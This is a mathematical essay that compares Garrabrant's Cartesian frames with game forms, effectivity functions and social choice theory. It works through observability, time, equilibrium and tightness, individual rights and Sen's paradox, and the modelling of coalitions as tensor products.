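The set {1, 2} means that he comes. It is observable in the larger table because each of her two ways of dressing for company occurs with each of her two ways of dressing alone. It is not observable in the smaller table, because copying "white" in {1, 2} and "blue" elsewhere would require the row 1, 2, 4, which that table lacks. Every column of the smaller table lies entirely inside or entirely outside {1, 2}, so the condition in the lemma is necessary for observability but not sufficient.

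Frames also rank the informed agent as strictly stronger. Sending each row and column to itself gives a morphism from the smaller table to the larger, but there is no morphism back. The column map of such a morphism would have to fix the third column, the only one with a 3 or a 4, and send each of the first two columns to one of those two. If it sent both to the same column, some row would have to become 1, 1, 3, which is not a row of the smaller table. If it sent them to different columns, the larger table's four rows would stay different from one another, but the smaller table has only two rows to match them.

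The information could be useful to person 2. Suppose she wants to match him if he comes and wear blue if she is alone, and thinks he probably prefers white. Then "white if he comes, blue if not" is her best plan, and she can follow it only if she knows whether he is coming. But the plan doesn't guarantee a match, and an effectivity function records only guarantees.

Let S be a set of outcomes such that every column lies entirely inside or entirely outside it, and give the agent all the conditional policies on S. Each new row contains the S-outcomes of some option a and the other outcomes of some option a′. It adds nothing to the agent's powers if and only if it contains all the outcomes of some old row. So the information goes unrecorded, leaving the agent's powers the same, exactly when, for any a and a′, the agent already had an option b whose outcomes in S are all among those of a and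 whose other outcomes are all among those of a′. At the party, b can be whichever shirt gives the desired outcome when she is alone, because both shirts leave the same two possibilities if he comes. In the original shirt table, with S = {ww, wb}, a = white and a′ = blue, b would have to give ww when he wears white and bb when he wears blue. She had no such option, so learning his colour gave her new powers.

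*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) gives a second definition of observability, which describes how the larger party table is built. The product C & D of two frames is a table in which the agent picks an option for each frame, and the environment picks one of the frames and an option in it. A set S is observable in C if and only if, after we merge duplicate rows and columns, C is the same as a product C₀ & C₁ in which all of C₀'s outcomes are in S and all of C₁'s are outside it. An agent that observes S therefore splits into two agents, one promised that the outcome will be in S and the other promised that it will not. At the party, C₀ is the 2×2 table of matches and mismatches, and C₁ is the single column with 3 and 4.

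The agent of a product can ensure a set only if it could do so in both frames. When person 2 dresses second, one frame has person 1 in white, and there person 2 can ensure any set that contains ww or wb. The other has person 1 in blue, and there she can ensure any set that contains bw or bb. Her powers in the product are therefore the sets that contain at least one outcome from each pair. Each pair allows three ways to do this, so she has 3 × 3 = 9 powers.

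### Recovering a game tree from a table

Garrabrant wanted to infer extensive-form games from normal-form games, as game theorists had tried to do decades earlier. In a game tree, an information set is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart when she moves. A subgame is a part of the tree that we can treat as a game on its own. Mailath, Swinkels and Samuelson (1993) point out in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games* that trees with the same reduced normal form can have different information sets and subgames. If these differences matter to how people should play, the reduced normal form seems to leave out something relevant, contrary to what Kohlberg and Mertens had argued.

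Mailath and colleagues resolve the tension with a property they call strategic independence. Information sets and subgames in a tree have this property, and the reduced table preserves it. They therefore use it to define information sets and subgames in the table. They then apply solution concepts that normally require a tree, such as subgame perfection and sequential equilibrium, to the reduced table alone.

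Their sequel, *Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games* (Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson 1994), describes these information sets as situations in which players can make certain decisions "as if they knew" that their opponents had chosen from a particular subset of their strategies. This description would also suit observability. We can express the idea as a condition on a group B of the agent's options and a set F of the environment's options in a frame. For any two options in B, there must be a third in B that gives the same outcomes as the first against F and as the second against everything outside F.

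Observability is the special case of this condition in which B contains all the agent's options, F contains the columns that lie inside S, and every other column lies outside S. The general condition is more sensitive in two ways. First, F is a set of columns and need not correspond to any set of outcomes. In the version of the shirt example with ww and bw merged, person 2 can get p or wb against white and p or bb against blue, and her four plans cover every combination. The condition therefore holds with F = {white}, although she observes nothing in Garrabrant's sense. Second, B need not include all the agent's options, so the condition can hold when information is available for some decisions but not for others.

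Swinkels and colleagues say that a tree represents a table if players in the tree actually know whatever they can act as if they knew. Some tables have no representation, as Mailath and his co-authors showed in the working-paper version. Swinkels and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for a representation to exist, and an algorithm that finds one whenever it does.

A 3×3 table illustrates what can go wrong:

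| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | p | p | q |
| Middle | s | t | q |
| Bottom | s | r | r |

1. Top and Middle both give q against Right. The row player can therefore choose between them as if she knew that her opponent had rejected Right, and in a representation he must already have done so.
2. Centre and Right both give r against Bottom. He can choose between them as if he knew that she had rejected Bottom, so she must already have done so.
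3. Middle and Bottom both give s against Left, so before she chooses between them, he must have rejected Left.
4. Left and Centre both give p against Top, so before he chooses between them, she must have rejected Top.

But rejecting Top means choosing between Top and Middle, which is the decision in step 1. Each decision would have to come before itself, so no tree can represent the table. Observability does not capture this circularity. The row player observes only ∅ and W, because the first two columns share p and the last two share r.

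The table cannot come from a game of perfect information, because the tables of such games are always tight and this one is not. For S = {p, r}, the row player cannot ensure S because no row lies inside S, and the column player cannot ensure the complement of S because every column contains p or r.

If every path through the tree also ends in a different outcome, each outcome must fill a rectangle, meaning all the cells where some set of rows meets some set of columns. Suppose a played against e leads to the same end point as a′ played against e′. Then a and a′ both make the row player's moves along that path, and e and e′ both make her opponent's, so a played against e′ must lead there too. The 3×3 table meets this requirement but is not tight. With ww and bw merged, the table in which person 2 dresses second is tight, but p fills four cells that do not form a rectangle, so any perfect-information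 tree for it must end in p in more than one place.

Garrabrant also became interested in rectangles. In a comment on the final post of his series, he suggests that one could prove much more about frames where every outcome fills a rectangle than about frames in general.

### Time in Cartesian frames

That final post, *Time in Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant 2020), deals with agents who act more than once. Yosef and Zoe choose a three-digit binary number together. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe sees it and picks the second, and Yosef sees the second and picks the third. Zoe has four possible rules for the second digit: always 0, always 1, copy the first digit, or negate it. Yosef picks a first digit and one of four similar rules for the third, so he has eight plans. His frame is an 8×4 table whose outcomes are the eight numbers from 000 to 111.

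Yosef knows the second digit when he picks the third, but he can't observe it in this frame. If Zoe copies, the second digit is 0 when Yosef starts with 0 and 1 when he starts with 1, so her column contains both kinds of outcome, which the lemma rules out for an observable digit. Observability requires that all of Yosef's choices, including his first, be able to depend on the second digit.

Garrabrant solves this by moving the first choice out of the agent and into the environment, an operation he calls externalising:

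1. Sort Yosef's eight plans into two groups of four by their first digit.
2. Let the environment choose the group as well as Zoe's rule. This gives 2 × 4 = 8 columns, which reduce to four when we merge duplicates, one for each possible pair of first and second digits.
3. Let the new agent pick one plan from each group, to follow if the environment chooses that group. It has 4 × 4 = 16 options, which are all the ways to make the third digit depend on the first two.

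The new agent has more options than Yosef but less control, since it no longer decides the first digit. It can observe the second digit, because it can choose the third digit separately for each column.

In general, Garrabrant represents a moment in time by a partition T of W that groups outcomes sharing the same history up to that moment. A partition V, such as the one that sorts the numbers by their second digit, is observable after time T if the agent can observe it once we externalise T. Later moments correspond to finer partitions, and Garrabrant proves that the agent never gains a controllable set or loses an observable one as the partition becomes finer. He describes time as a kind of ritual in which an agent gives up control of the world and receives the ability to condition on it.

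We can watch this exchange by counting how many of the 256 sets of numbers Yosef can observe and control:

| History fixed so far | Observable sets | Controllable sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 162 |
| First digit | 16 | 16 |
| First two digits | 16 | 16 |
| All three digits | 256 | 0 |

At the start, Yosef controls a set if some row lies inside it and some row lies outside it. Each row contains two numbers that share a first digit and differ in the second. Of the 256 sets, 49 have no row inside, 49 have no row outside, and 4 belong to both groups, so Yosef controls 256 − 49 − 49 + 4 = 162 sets. Once the first digit is fixed, the eight numbers form four pairs with the same first two digits. Yosef can observe any union of these pairs, and he controls the sets that contain exactly one number from each pair. There are 2⁴ = 16 sets of each kind.

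The two middle rows of the table are the same because Zoe's choice was part of Yosef's environment from the beginning, so her move does not change his frame. The second digit therefore already counts as observable when only the first digit is fixed, before Zoe has chosen. Garrabrant intends the externalised frame to represent Yosef from that moment onward, and all his remaining choices can depend on the second digit. So "observable after T" doesn't mean that the agent knows the fact at time T.

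The broader condition for information sets detects Yosef's information without externalising anything. Let B be his four plans that start with 0, and let F be Zoe's rules "0" and "copy", which both make the second digit 0 when the first is 0. For any two plans in B, there is a plan in B that matches one of them against the rules in F and the other against Zoe's other two rules. The plans that start with 1 satisfy the condition in the same way, with "0" and "negate" as F.

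Garrabrant's definition also requires the partition T as an input. Given a moment, it determines what the later agent can condition on, but it doesn't find the moments in the table. The algorithm of Swinkels and colleagues, by contrast, starts from a table and produces a whole tree whenever a representation exists. Garrabrant sketches a way to do without a given T, which is to collect all pairs of partitions such that some part of the agent could choose one while observing the other, and see how fine each can be for a given fineness of the other. He thinks the resulting frontier "looks a lot like time", but he doesn't develop the idea, and he says he is unsure whether his published definition is the right one.

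A year later, Garrabrant was more critical. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), he concludes that frames mostly fail to capture a meaningful notion of time, and that his newer theory, finite factored sets, succeeds. A factored set describes each possible world by its values on several independent factors. With only two factors, it is in effect a Cartesian frame that doesn't label which factor is the agent and which is the environment.

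## What follows from leaving preferences out?

Game forms and effectivity functions leave preferences out, as Cartesian frames do. The contrast that Garrabrant and colleagues draw with social choice theory therefore applies only to work on merging individual rankings into a group ranking, such as Arrow's theorem. Suppose there are at least three alternatives, the group prefers x to y whenever everybody does, and the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow proved that the group's ranking must then always match one particular individual's, who is called a dictator.

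The second part of their contrast is that a group in a frame can have options that its members lack, whereas in Arrow's theorem the group and its members all rank the same alternatives. Game forms differ from Arrow's theorem in the same way, because a coalition has joint strategies that its members lack individually. Peleg adopted effectivity functions to avoid Arrow's theorem. Arrow had defined a constitution as a rule for merging rankings, and his theorem implies that no satisfactory constitution of that kind exists.

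The main difference is that social choice theorists then put preferences back. They ask whether a game form has an equilibrium for every possible preference profile (one ranking of the outcomes for each player). Garrabrant's theory has no counterpart to this question, although we can ask it about any frame.

### Equilibrium and tightness

In the shirt table, a Nash equilibrium is a cell that neither person wants to leave by changing only their own shirt. There are 24 strict rankings of the four outcomes, so two people have 24 × 24 = 576 profiles. In 72 of them, one eighth, the table has no equilibrium unless people randomise. These are the profiles in which one person always prefers to match the other's shirt and the other always prefers to differ. This is Gibbard's first paradox. The problem also occurs under other procedures, since Peleg's proof shows that no game form with the same powers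 has an equilibrium if person 2 ranks both matches above both mismatches and person 1 does the reverse.

When a two-player game form has no equilibrium for some preferences, the cause is always that the form isn't tight. A form is tight if, for every set S of outcomes, one player can ensure S or the other can ensure its complement. Vladimir Gurvich proved in 1975 that every finite, tight two-player game form has an equilibrium for every preference profile. The converse also holds, by the argument Peleg used for the shirts. If one player wants S, the other wants its complement, and neither can ensure what they want, then whoever is losing can always switch strategies and win.

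*Computing lexicographically safe Nash equilibria in finite two-person games* (Gurvich and Naumova, 2021) gives a short proof that also shows how to find an equilibrium, assuming that neither player has ties in their ranking.

1. The row player compares any two rows by finding the worst outcome that occurs in only one of them. The row without it is safer. She chooses a safest row a. Let R be its range.
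2. The column player chooses his favourite outcome x in R.
3. Some column e shares only x with R, and every other outcome in e is worse than x for the row player.
4. The cell a·e is in both the row and the column, so it is x. She cannot gain by changing rows, since the rest of column e is worse for her. He cannot gain by changing columns, since x is his favourite outcome in her row.

Step 3 is the step that needs tightness. Suppose there were no such column. Then every column would contain either an outcome of R other than x or an outcome that she prefers to x. Pick one such outcome from each column, and let T be the set of outcomes picked. Whatever the column, she can reply with a row that gives an outcome in T, so by tightness she has a single row whose outcomes all lie in T. That row does not contain x, and she prefers any outcome in it that is not in R to x. The row is therefore safer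 than a, which contradicts the choice of a.

The table in which person 2 dresses second is tight, so we can try this on it. Let person 2 rank the outcomes ww, bb, bw, wb, from best to worst, and person 1 rank them bw, wb, ww, bb. Person 2's safest plan is to copy, which limits the outcome to ww or bb. Person 1 prefers ww, so he wears white. Person 2 then has no reason to change her plan, because the only other outcome she could get is wb, her worst. This table therefore has an equilibrium under the same preferences that made the simultaneous table unstable, but it also gives person 2 the power to force a match.

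The row player can find her safest row without knowing the column player's preferences, which Gurvich and Naumova regard as useful in applications. But if both players choose their safest strategies, the result need not be an equilibrium. Reversing the players' roles in the construction gives an equilibrium that may differ from the first.

To test for stability, it is enough to check the games in which each outcome is a win for one player and a loss for the other, rather than every preference profile. For the shirts, the only such games without an equilibrium are the two in which one person wants a match and the other a mismatch. Checking every such game becomes impractical as the number of outcomes grows, and no known algorithm tests a table for tightness in time polynomial in its size.

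These results apply to any finite frame in which both sides have options and preferences. If the environment is the weather, it has no preferences to satisfy, and an equilibrium tells us little. But another version of the theorem still applies. A finite frame is tight if and only if, for every utility function u on the outcomes,

max over a of min over e of u(a·e) = min over e of max over a of u(a·e).

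The left side is the utility that the agent can guarantee when it chooses without seeing the environment's option, and the right side is what it can guarantee when it sees that option first. So in a tight frame, seeing the option first never improves the agent's guarantee, whatever the agent values.

For three players, tightness is neither necessary nor sufficient. To see that it isn't necessary, suppose three friends decide whether to hold a party. Each writes down 0, 1 or "no". If at least two write "no", there is no party. Otherwise they add up the numbers, counting "no" as 0, and hold the party if the total is even. One friend alone cannot prevent the party, because the other two can make the total even. The other two cannot guarantee it either, because the third can make the total odd. The form is therefore not tight. Yet all three writing "no" is an equilibrium whatever their preferences,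 since no one person can change the outcome.

### Powers that allow stable procedures

With more than two players, a society that has settled on a distribution of power can still look for a stable procedure among the many that represent it. *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms*, a 2017 survey by Peleg and Holzman, gives exact conditions for three kinds of stability, for finitely many players and outcomes. Each condition assumes that the powers are closed under supersets and superadditive, which ensures that some game form gives the players those powers.

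We call a set reachable for a person if she is beta-effective for it, meaning that the others together cannot keep her out of it. Some game form with the given powers has an ordinary Nash equilibrium for every preference profile if and only if any choice of one reachable set per person leaves at least one outcome common to all the chosen sets. The shirts fail this test because "match" is reachable for person 2 and "mismatch" for person 1, and these sets have no outcome in common.

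Another of Gibbard's examples passes the test. Angelina can stay single, marry Edwin or marry a judge, and each marriage needs the consent of both partners. Any two of the three people can keep Angelina single by refusing to marry, so every set reachable for the third person contains that outcome. The chosen sets therefore all contain "single". Each person has a right worth having, but these rights exclude few outcomes, and Peleg and Holzman conclude that stability requires individual rights to be weak in this sense.

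At an equilibrium, everybody may still prefer some other outcome. An outcome is Pareto optimal if there is no such alternative. A game form is acceptable if it has an equilibrium for every profile and all its equilibria are Pareto optimal. This also requires that two disjoint coalitions can never veto the same outcome. Suppose they could both veto x, and everybody likes x best and is indifferent between all the other outcomes. If both coalitions use their vetoes, no single player can bring about x, so the result is an equilibrium that everybody considers worse than x.

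The price of acceptability is high. If an effectivity function has an acceptable game form, at most one person can exclude any outcome alone, so minimal liberalism in Peleg's sense fails. The proof is short:

1. Suppose person h can exclude y and person k can exclude x. Nobody else can exclude either outcome, because two disjoint coalitions cannot veto the same one. In particular, x and y are different.
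2. Everybody except k, acting together, cannot exclude x, so {x} is reachable for k. In the same way, {y} is reachable for h.
3. These two reachable sets have no outcome in common, so the condition for Nash equilibrium fails.

The kingmaker form, due to Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler, is acceptable. Player 1 appoints player 2 or player 3, who can then pick any outcome. None of the three can exclude an outcome alone, since player 1 does not pick the outcome and the other two may not be appointed.

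The third kind of stability is strong equilibrium, in which no coalition can change its joint strategy in a way that benefits all its members. Some game form with the given powers has a strong equilibrium for every preference profile if and only if the powers are tight and convex. Convexity means that if coalition K can force S and coalition L can force T, then either K ∪ L can force S ∩ T or K ∩ L can force S ∪ T.

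Majority powers with three voters and three outcomes are tight but not convex. Convexity fails because voters 1 and 2 can force {x} and voters 2 and 3 can force {y}, but all three together cannot force the empty set, and voter 2 alone cannot force {x, y}. The instability is the Condorcet paradox, which appears when the voters rank the outcomes xyz, yzx and zxy. For every outcome, two voters prefer the same alternative to it and can impose that alternative.

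Vetoing in turn avoids the problem. Suppose there is one more outcome than there are voters, and each voter in turn strikes out the remaining outcome they like least, until one is left. A coalition that wanted a rejected outcome instead would need the voter who struck it out, but that voter prefers the outcome that was left.

| What every profile must have | What the powers must satisfy | Example |
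|---|---|---|
| A Nash equilibrium | Reachable sets, one for each person, always have an outcome in common | Angelina and her suitors |
| A Nash equilibrium, with every equilibrium Pareto optimal | The condition above, and no outcome that two disjoint coalitions can veto | The kingmaker |
| A strong equilibrium | Tightness and convexity | Vetoing in turn |

A related result limits how many alternatives a committee can choose among. Peleg and Holzman consider voting rules that give winning coalitions full power and under which honest voting produces the same outcome as some strong equilibrium. If a committee of five decides by simple majority, such a rule exists only for two alternatives. If four votes are needed, one also exists for three alternatives. Any two members can then block an alternative, but blocking all three would take six members.

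### Rights with preferences and without them

Social choice theorists came to describe rights by game forms through a dispute with Amartya Sen, whose account of liberty depended on preferences. Pattanaik and Xu (2006) explain in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* that Sen held a person has a right only if she is decisive over some pair of outcomes. This means that if she prefers one of the two, society must not choose the other when her preferred outcome is available. The two outcomes are meant to differ only in her private affairs.

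Sen used this condition to derive his liberal paradox. In his example, there is one copy of a book, which person 1, person 2 or nobody will read. Person 1, a prude, would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let person 2 enjoy it. Person 2 would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it herself than have nobody read it.

- Person 1 is decisive over whether he or nobody reads it, so society must reject "person 1 reads it".
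- Person 2 is decisive over whether she or nobody reads it, so society must reject "nobody reads it".
- Both prefer "person 1 reads it" to "person 2 reads it", so society must reject "person 2 reads it" if it respects unanimous preferences.

Nothing is left to choose.

In the shirt example, liberty alone can produce the contradiction. Suppose each person is decisive over every pair of outcomes that differ only in the colour of that person's own shirt. This rules out every outcome except those where neither person would gain by changing shirts, which are the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous table. If person 2 wants to match and person 1 wants to differ, all four outcomes are ruled out. In this example, Sen's requirement therefore means that society must always choose an equilibrium.

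Suppose person 2 wants her shirt to match person 1's, guesses that he will wear blue, and puts on blue herself, but he wears white. She prefers ww to the actual outcome, wb, and the two differ only in her own shirt, so by Sen's standard society has violated her right. But nobody stopped her from wearing whatever she liked. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) objected that Sen's concept often conflicts with our intuitive view of rights and misses important categories of them. They proposed using game forms instead, so that a right is the freedom to choose among permitted strategies. Gärdenfors had already described rights without preferences, but in terms of sets of outcomes rather than strategies.

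Pattanaik and Xu arrange these accounts by two distinctions:

| | Depends on preferences | Free of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Based on outcomes | Sen | Gärdenfors |
| Based on actions | No account listed | Gaertner and colleagues; earlier, Robert Nozick and Robert Sugden |

Effectivity functions belong with Gärdenfors's account of rights, while Cartesian frames, if we use them to describe rights at all, belong with the account of Gaertner and colleagues. These two preference-free accounts may be closer than the table suggests. In *Rights as alternative game forms*, Deb (2004) distinguishes three dimensions of rights (protocol, autonomy and power) and shows that, under a certain condition, the effectivity function captures everything about a game form that matters for rights. He interprets this condition both as a form of individual liberty and as a rejection of consequentialism, the view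 that only consequences matter.

Game forms do not remove Sen's paradox. Suppose each shirt-wearer ranks the outcomes in this order, from best to worst: being the only one in blue, both wearing white, both wearing blue, and being the only one in white. Wearing blue is better for each of them whatever the other does, so they end up in bb. No one interferes with anyone's choice of shirt, but by exercising their rights they reach an outcome that both like less than ww. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Peleg identifies it with Gibbard's second paradox. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, note that several versions of the liberal paradox survive the move to game forms, and that the theorists who proposed this move never claimed to resolve the paradox.

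Some social choice rules give two people decisiveness, Sen's original kind of right, and always choose an outcome if everyone ranks it first. A game form implements a rule if its Nash equilibria always yield exactly the outcomes that the rule selects. Peleg also proved that no game form can implement any of these rules for every set of available outcomes.

### Who decides which strategies count?

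Sen replied to Gaertner and colleagues that the important question was how society decides which strategies to admit. "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'," he wrote in 1992. Suzumura and Yoshihara illustrate the problem with a smoker and a non-smoker in a railway compartment. The railway company can choose between two sets of rules. Under the first, the smoker may smoke if he likes:

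| | Leave if he smokes | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | smoke, she leaves | smoke, she stays |
| Do not smoke | no smoke | no smoke |

Under the second, he needs the non-smoker's permission:

| | Permit and stay | Permit, but leave if he smokes | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke if permitted | smoke, she stays | smoke, she leaves | no smoke |
| Do not smoke | no smoke | no smoke | no smoke |

Under the first set of rules, the smoker controls whether there is smoke, in Garrabrant's sense of control. Under the second, either passenger can ensure clean air and neither can ensure smoke, just as either member of the two-person board could block a motion. Both forms are tight, so both have an equilibrium for every profile. The company can't decide which to adopt from tightness or the definition of a game form.

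Suzumura and Yoshihara treat choosing a game form as conferring rights. In their two-stage account, society first chooses the rules, and people then play the game. At the first stage, each person ranks pairs consisting of a game form and one of its equilibrium outcomes, so someone may prefer clean air by consent to clean air by decree. Suzumura and Yoshihara then impose versions of Arrow's conditions on how society combines these rankings, and find circumstances in which it can choose a liberal game form without a dictator. This brings preferences about procedures back into the theory, along with the kind of problem Peleg was trying to avoid.

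Sen's reply may not apply to Cartesian frames. Garrabrant and colleagues take as given a set of acts that the agent can freely choose among. If these are things the agent is able to do, which ones to include is a factual question. For example, whether person 2 can wear a blue shirt depends on whether they own one, and society doesn't need to admit wearing one as a strategy.

But the railway example shows how easily a table can reflect permissions as well as abilities. The smoker can physically smoke without permission, and the second table leaves this option out only because the rules forbid it. A table of his abilities would include it, and he could then ensure smoke under either set of rules. Peleg leaves out such options by considering only "legal" game forms, whose strategies never conflict with anyone's rights or obligations.

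We can do the same with frames. Starting from a table of abilities, we delete the forbidden rows, using the operation by which an agent commits to a subset of its options. The operation accepts any subset, so the theory gives no basis for choosing which rows a law ought to delete. Sen's reply therefore applies in full when a frame describes rights. When a frame describes abilities, the corresponding difficulty is finding out what the agent can actually do.

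Pattanaik and Xu distinguish rights, which impose obligations on other people, from freedom, which need not. Warlords may be free to kill, but nobody has a duty to let them. A person can have much of one and little of the other. A frame of abilities describes freedom in this sense, and a frame of permissions comes closer to describing rights.

Some rights give their holder nothing to choose. The right not to be arrested without a warrant, for example, restricts only the state. We can represent it by deleting the columns in which the state makes such arrests. If W still contains the outcome "arrested without a warrant", any agent with at least one option can ensure that it does not occur. Peleg's effectivity functions cannot represent this protection, because he requires the game form to reach every outcome in W, so we would have to remove the forbidden outcome from W.

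Other rights depend on motives. Pattanaik and Xu's example is the right to criticise the government, which forbids officials to penalise a critic for the criticism but not for other reasons. A column in a frame can specify that officials will fine the critic, but not why. Game forms have the same limitation, so this right would need an account based on both actions and preferences. Pattanaik and Xu list no existing theory that combines the two.

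### Adding utilities and probabilities to a frame

A frame does not include preferences, so we cannot tell from it which option the agent will choose, or whether the agent and its environment are opponents or partners. Garrabrant and colleagues hope to study whether the values of a group's members agree with the group's values, but they would first have to add values to the theory.

The smallest addition to a model without preferences is a preference ranking for the agent alone. Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, uses such a ranking to compare how much freedom different game forms give an individual. He leaves out other people's preferences, arguing that a change in them should not affect how free someone is. He includes the individual's own preferences, following Sen's argument that the freedom a menu offers depends on how the person choosing values its options.

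Bervoets studies two criteria for comparing game forms. "Max" uses the best outcome that could occur, and "MaxMin" uses the best outcome that the individual can guarantee as a minimum. Suppose someone enjoys walking in a forest, and a new law allows the neighbours to hunt there. The walker still has every old option, but the forest is now dangerous. The law adds columns to the walker's frame, which can lower MaxMin but not Max.

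MaxMin fits naturally with the theory of frames. We can calculate it from the sets that the agent can ensure, and morphisms carry these sets forward, so it never falls along a morphism. Max depends only on which outcomes occur somewhere in the table, and it can fall. For example, there is a morphism from the table with hunters to the table without them. If the neighbours' new options could also lead to an outcome better than all the others, such as a gift of venison, the second table would lack that outcome and its Max would be lower.

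Numerical utilities can replace the outcomes, as they did in the payoff table for matching pennies. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an agent may ask for chocolate or not. The environment determines whether the only fruit available is oranges or apples, and whether there is also chocolate. The agent values either fruit at 2 and chocolate at 3. The original table has four columns, but after the replacement the two fruits look alike and the columns merge in pairs:

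| | Fruit only | Fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| Do not ask | 2 | 2 |

This is all the agent needs to make a decision, but it no longer shows which fruit the agent gets. If somebody else cares about the fruit, it is better to keep the original outcomes and add a separate utility function for each person.

Probabilities are harder to add. A natural first step is to put a probability distribution μ on the environment's options. Morphisms then behave well. Let (g, h) be a morphism from C to D, where both frames are finite, and let μ be a distribution on the options of D's environment. The map h turns μ into a distribution on the options of C's environment, by giving each column of C the total probability of the columns that h sends to it. Since a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f, for any utility function u we have

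Σ μ(f) u(a·h(f)) = Σ μ(f) u(g(a)⋆f),

where both sums run over all f. The left side is the expected utility of a in C, and the right side is that of g(a) in D. So D's agent can expect at least as much as C's agent would under the translated probabilities, whatever the two agents value, as long as they value the same things.

Using a single distribution over the columns, however, assumes that the agent's choice is no evidence about the environment's. This assumption fails in Newcomb's problem, which Garrabrant and colleagues use to introduce decision matrices. An agent can take an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. If the columns are "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty", taking both boxes is worth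 $1,000 more in each column, so it has the higher expected value under every distribution.

We can also read the columns as functions from the agent's options to outcomes, as Garrabrant suggests:

| | The predictor is right | The predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the predictor is right with probability 0.9, taking one box is worth $900,000 on average and taking both is worth $101,000. The recommendation has reversed because we chose different columns. Philosophers disagree about which answer is correct, and adding probabilities to frames will not settle this unless the theory also specifies what may count as a column.

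Social choice theorists have gone further in combining powers with chance. Peleg and Holzman report a theorem by Peleg and Shmuel Zamir about people with private information, whose beliefs and utilities are given. Each person submits a ranking of the outcomes and a report of their private information, and a lottery then picks the outcome. A coalition can force a set S if it can ensure that only outcomes in S have a positive chance. Every effectivity function that is superadditive and closed under supersets has a procedure of this kind with an equilibrium in which nobody randomises what they submit. That includes the powers of the two shirt-wearers, for which no ordinary game form is always stable. But the lottery may depend on the given beliefs and utilities, whereas Gurvich's theorem guarantees a single tight table that works for every profile.

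## Are groups and subagents the same as coalitions?

A member of a coalition is a subagent of it in Garrabrant's sense, but an agent can also be a subagent without belonging to any larger group. Two people's frames are enough to define a team, but that team may be weaker than the coalition they would form in the actual game.

Garrabrant uses "subagent" for two relationships. A football player is a multiplicative subagent of the team, and an agent who has made a commitment is an additive subagent of the same agent before the commitment. The committed agent has fewer options than before. The player's options are coarser than the team's, since each leaves open what the rest of the team will do.

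### Members of a larger coalition

A frame C is a multiplicative subagent of a frame D if there are sets X, Y and Z and a function f from X × Y × Z to W such that, after we merge duplicate rows and columns,

- C is the table with rows X, columns Y × Z and entries f(x, y, z);
- D is the table with rows X × Y, columns Z and the same entries.

We get C from D by externalising the choice of y, so this is called the externalising definition.

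If a coalition K is contained in a larger coalition L, then C_K is a multiplicative subagent of C_L. Let X be the set of K's joint strategies, Y the set of joint strategies of L's other members, Z the set of joint strategies of everyone outside L, and f the outcome function of the game form. K chooses x and faces y and z, while L chooses x and y and faces only z. For example, if K is person 2 and L is both shirt-wearers, X and Y each contain two shirts, and Z has a single element because nobody is left to choose.

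So L can force everything K can, since L can add any y to K's strategy. This requires at least one y, which a game form always has. In Garrabrant's theory Y may be empty, and then the rule can fail. D's agent then has no options and can't force anything, but C's agent, if it has an option, can vacuously force everything because there are no possible environments.

The correspondence also works in reverse. When X, Y and Z are all non-empty, f is a three-player game form in which C is the frame of player 1 and D is the frame of players 1 and 2 together. But a game form comes with a fixed list of players, whereas the definition of a subagent requires only that some suitable X, Y and Z exist, so Y might be part of a single person's choice.

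The definition is symmetric in X and Z, so if C is a multiplicative subagent of D, then D\* is a multiplicative subagent of C\*. For coalitions, this means that if K is contained in L, everyone outside L is also outside K.

### Making a team from two frames

To find the frame of two coalitions acting together, a social choice theorist goes back to the game form. The tensor product does without it. Given only the frames C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), the tensor C ⊗ D is the frame of a team that makes both agents' choices. Its rows are the pairs (a, b). Its columns are the pairs of functions g from A to F and h from B to E such that

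a·h(b) = b⋆g(a) for every a in A and every b in B.

This common value is the entry in row (a, b) and column (g, h).

The columns are pairs of functions because each member of the team is part of the other's environment. Once we fix what the rest of the world does, each choice b by D's agent gives C's agent an environment h(b) in E, and each choice a by C's agent gives D's agent an environment g(a) in F. Both descriptions are of the same event, so they must give the same outcome. The pairs (g, h) that satisfy this condition are exactly the morphisms from C to D\*.

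The tensor behaves like a union of coalitions in some simple ways. The order of the two frames doesn't matter, up to renaming, and a coalition's frame stays the same when combined with the empty coalition's frame, once we merge duplicates.

It is also superadditive by construction. Suppose a ensures S in C and b ensures T in D. In any column (g, h), the team's choice (a, b) gives an outcome that equals a·h(b), which is in S, and also equals b⋆g(a), which is in T. So:

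If S ∈ Ensure(C) and T ∈ Ensure(D), then S ∩ T ∈ Ensure(C ⊗ D).

Peleg has to impose superadditivity as a condition, because his lists of powers come before any procedure.

If S and T have no outcome in common, the same argument shows that the tensor has no columns, since an entry would have to belong to both sets. The team has options but no environment. This never happens with two disjoint coalitions in one game form, because they can always play their strategies for S and T at the same time. It happens if we combine person 2's original shirt frame with itself, because one copy of her could wear white while the other wears blue. A missing environment is therefore a sign that the two agents overlap or cannot exist in the same world.

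However, the sign is not reliable. When the only outcomes are "same" and "different", the two shirt-wearers have identical frames, up to renaming. Combining person 2 with herself therefore gives the same table as combining her with person 1, and that table has columns.

### When the team is weaker than the coalition

In a two-player game form, the players' frames are C and C\*, and the condition on the tensor's columns becomes

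a·h(e) = g(a)·e for every a in A and every e in E.

This is the definition of a morphism from C to itself. The identity, which leaves every option unchanged, always satisfies it, and its column lists the actual outcomes a·e. The frame of both players together has only this column, so the tensor matches the real coalition exactly when every morphism from C to itself gives the same outcomes as the identity.

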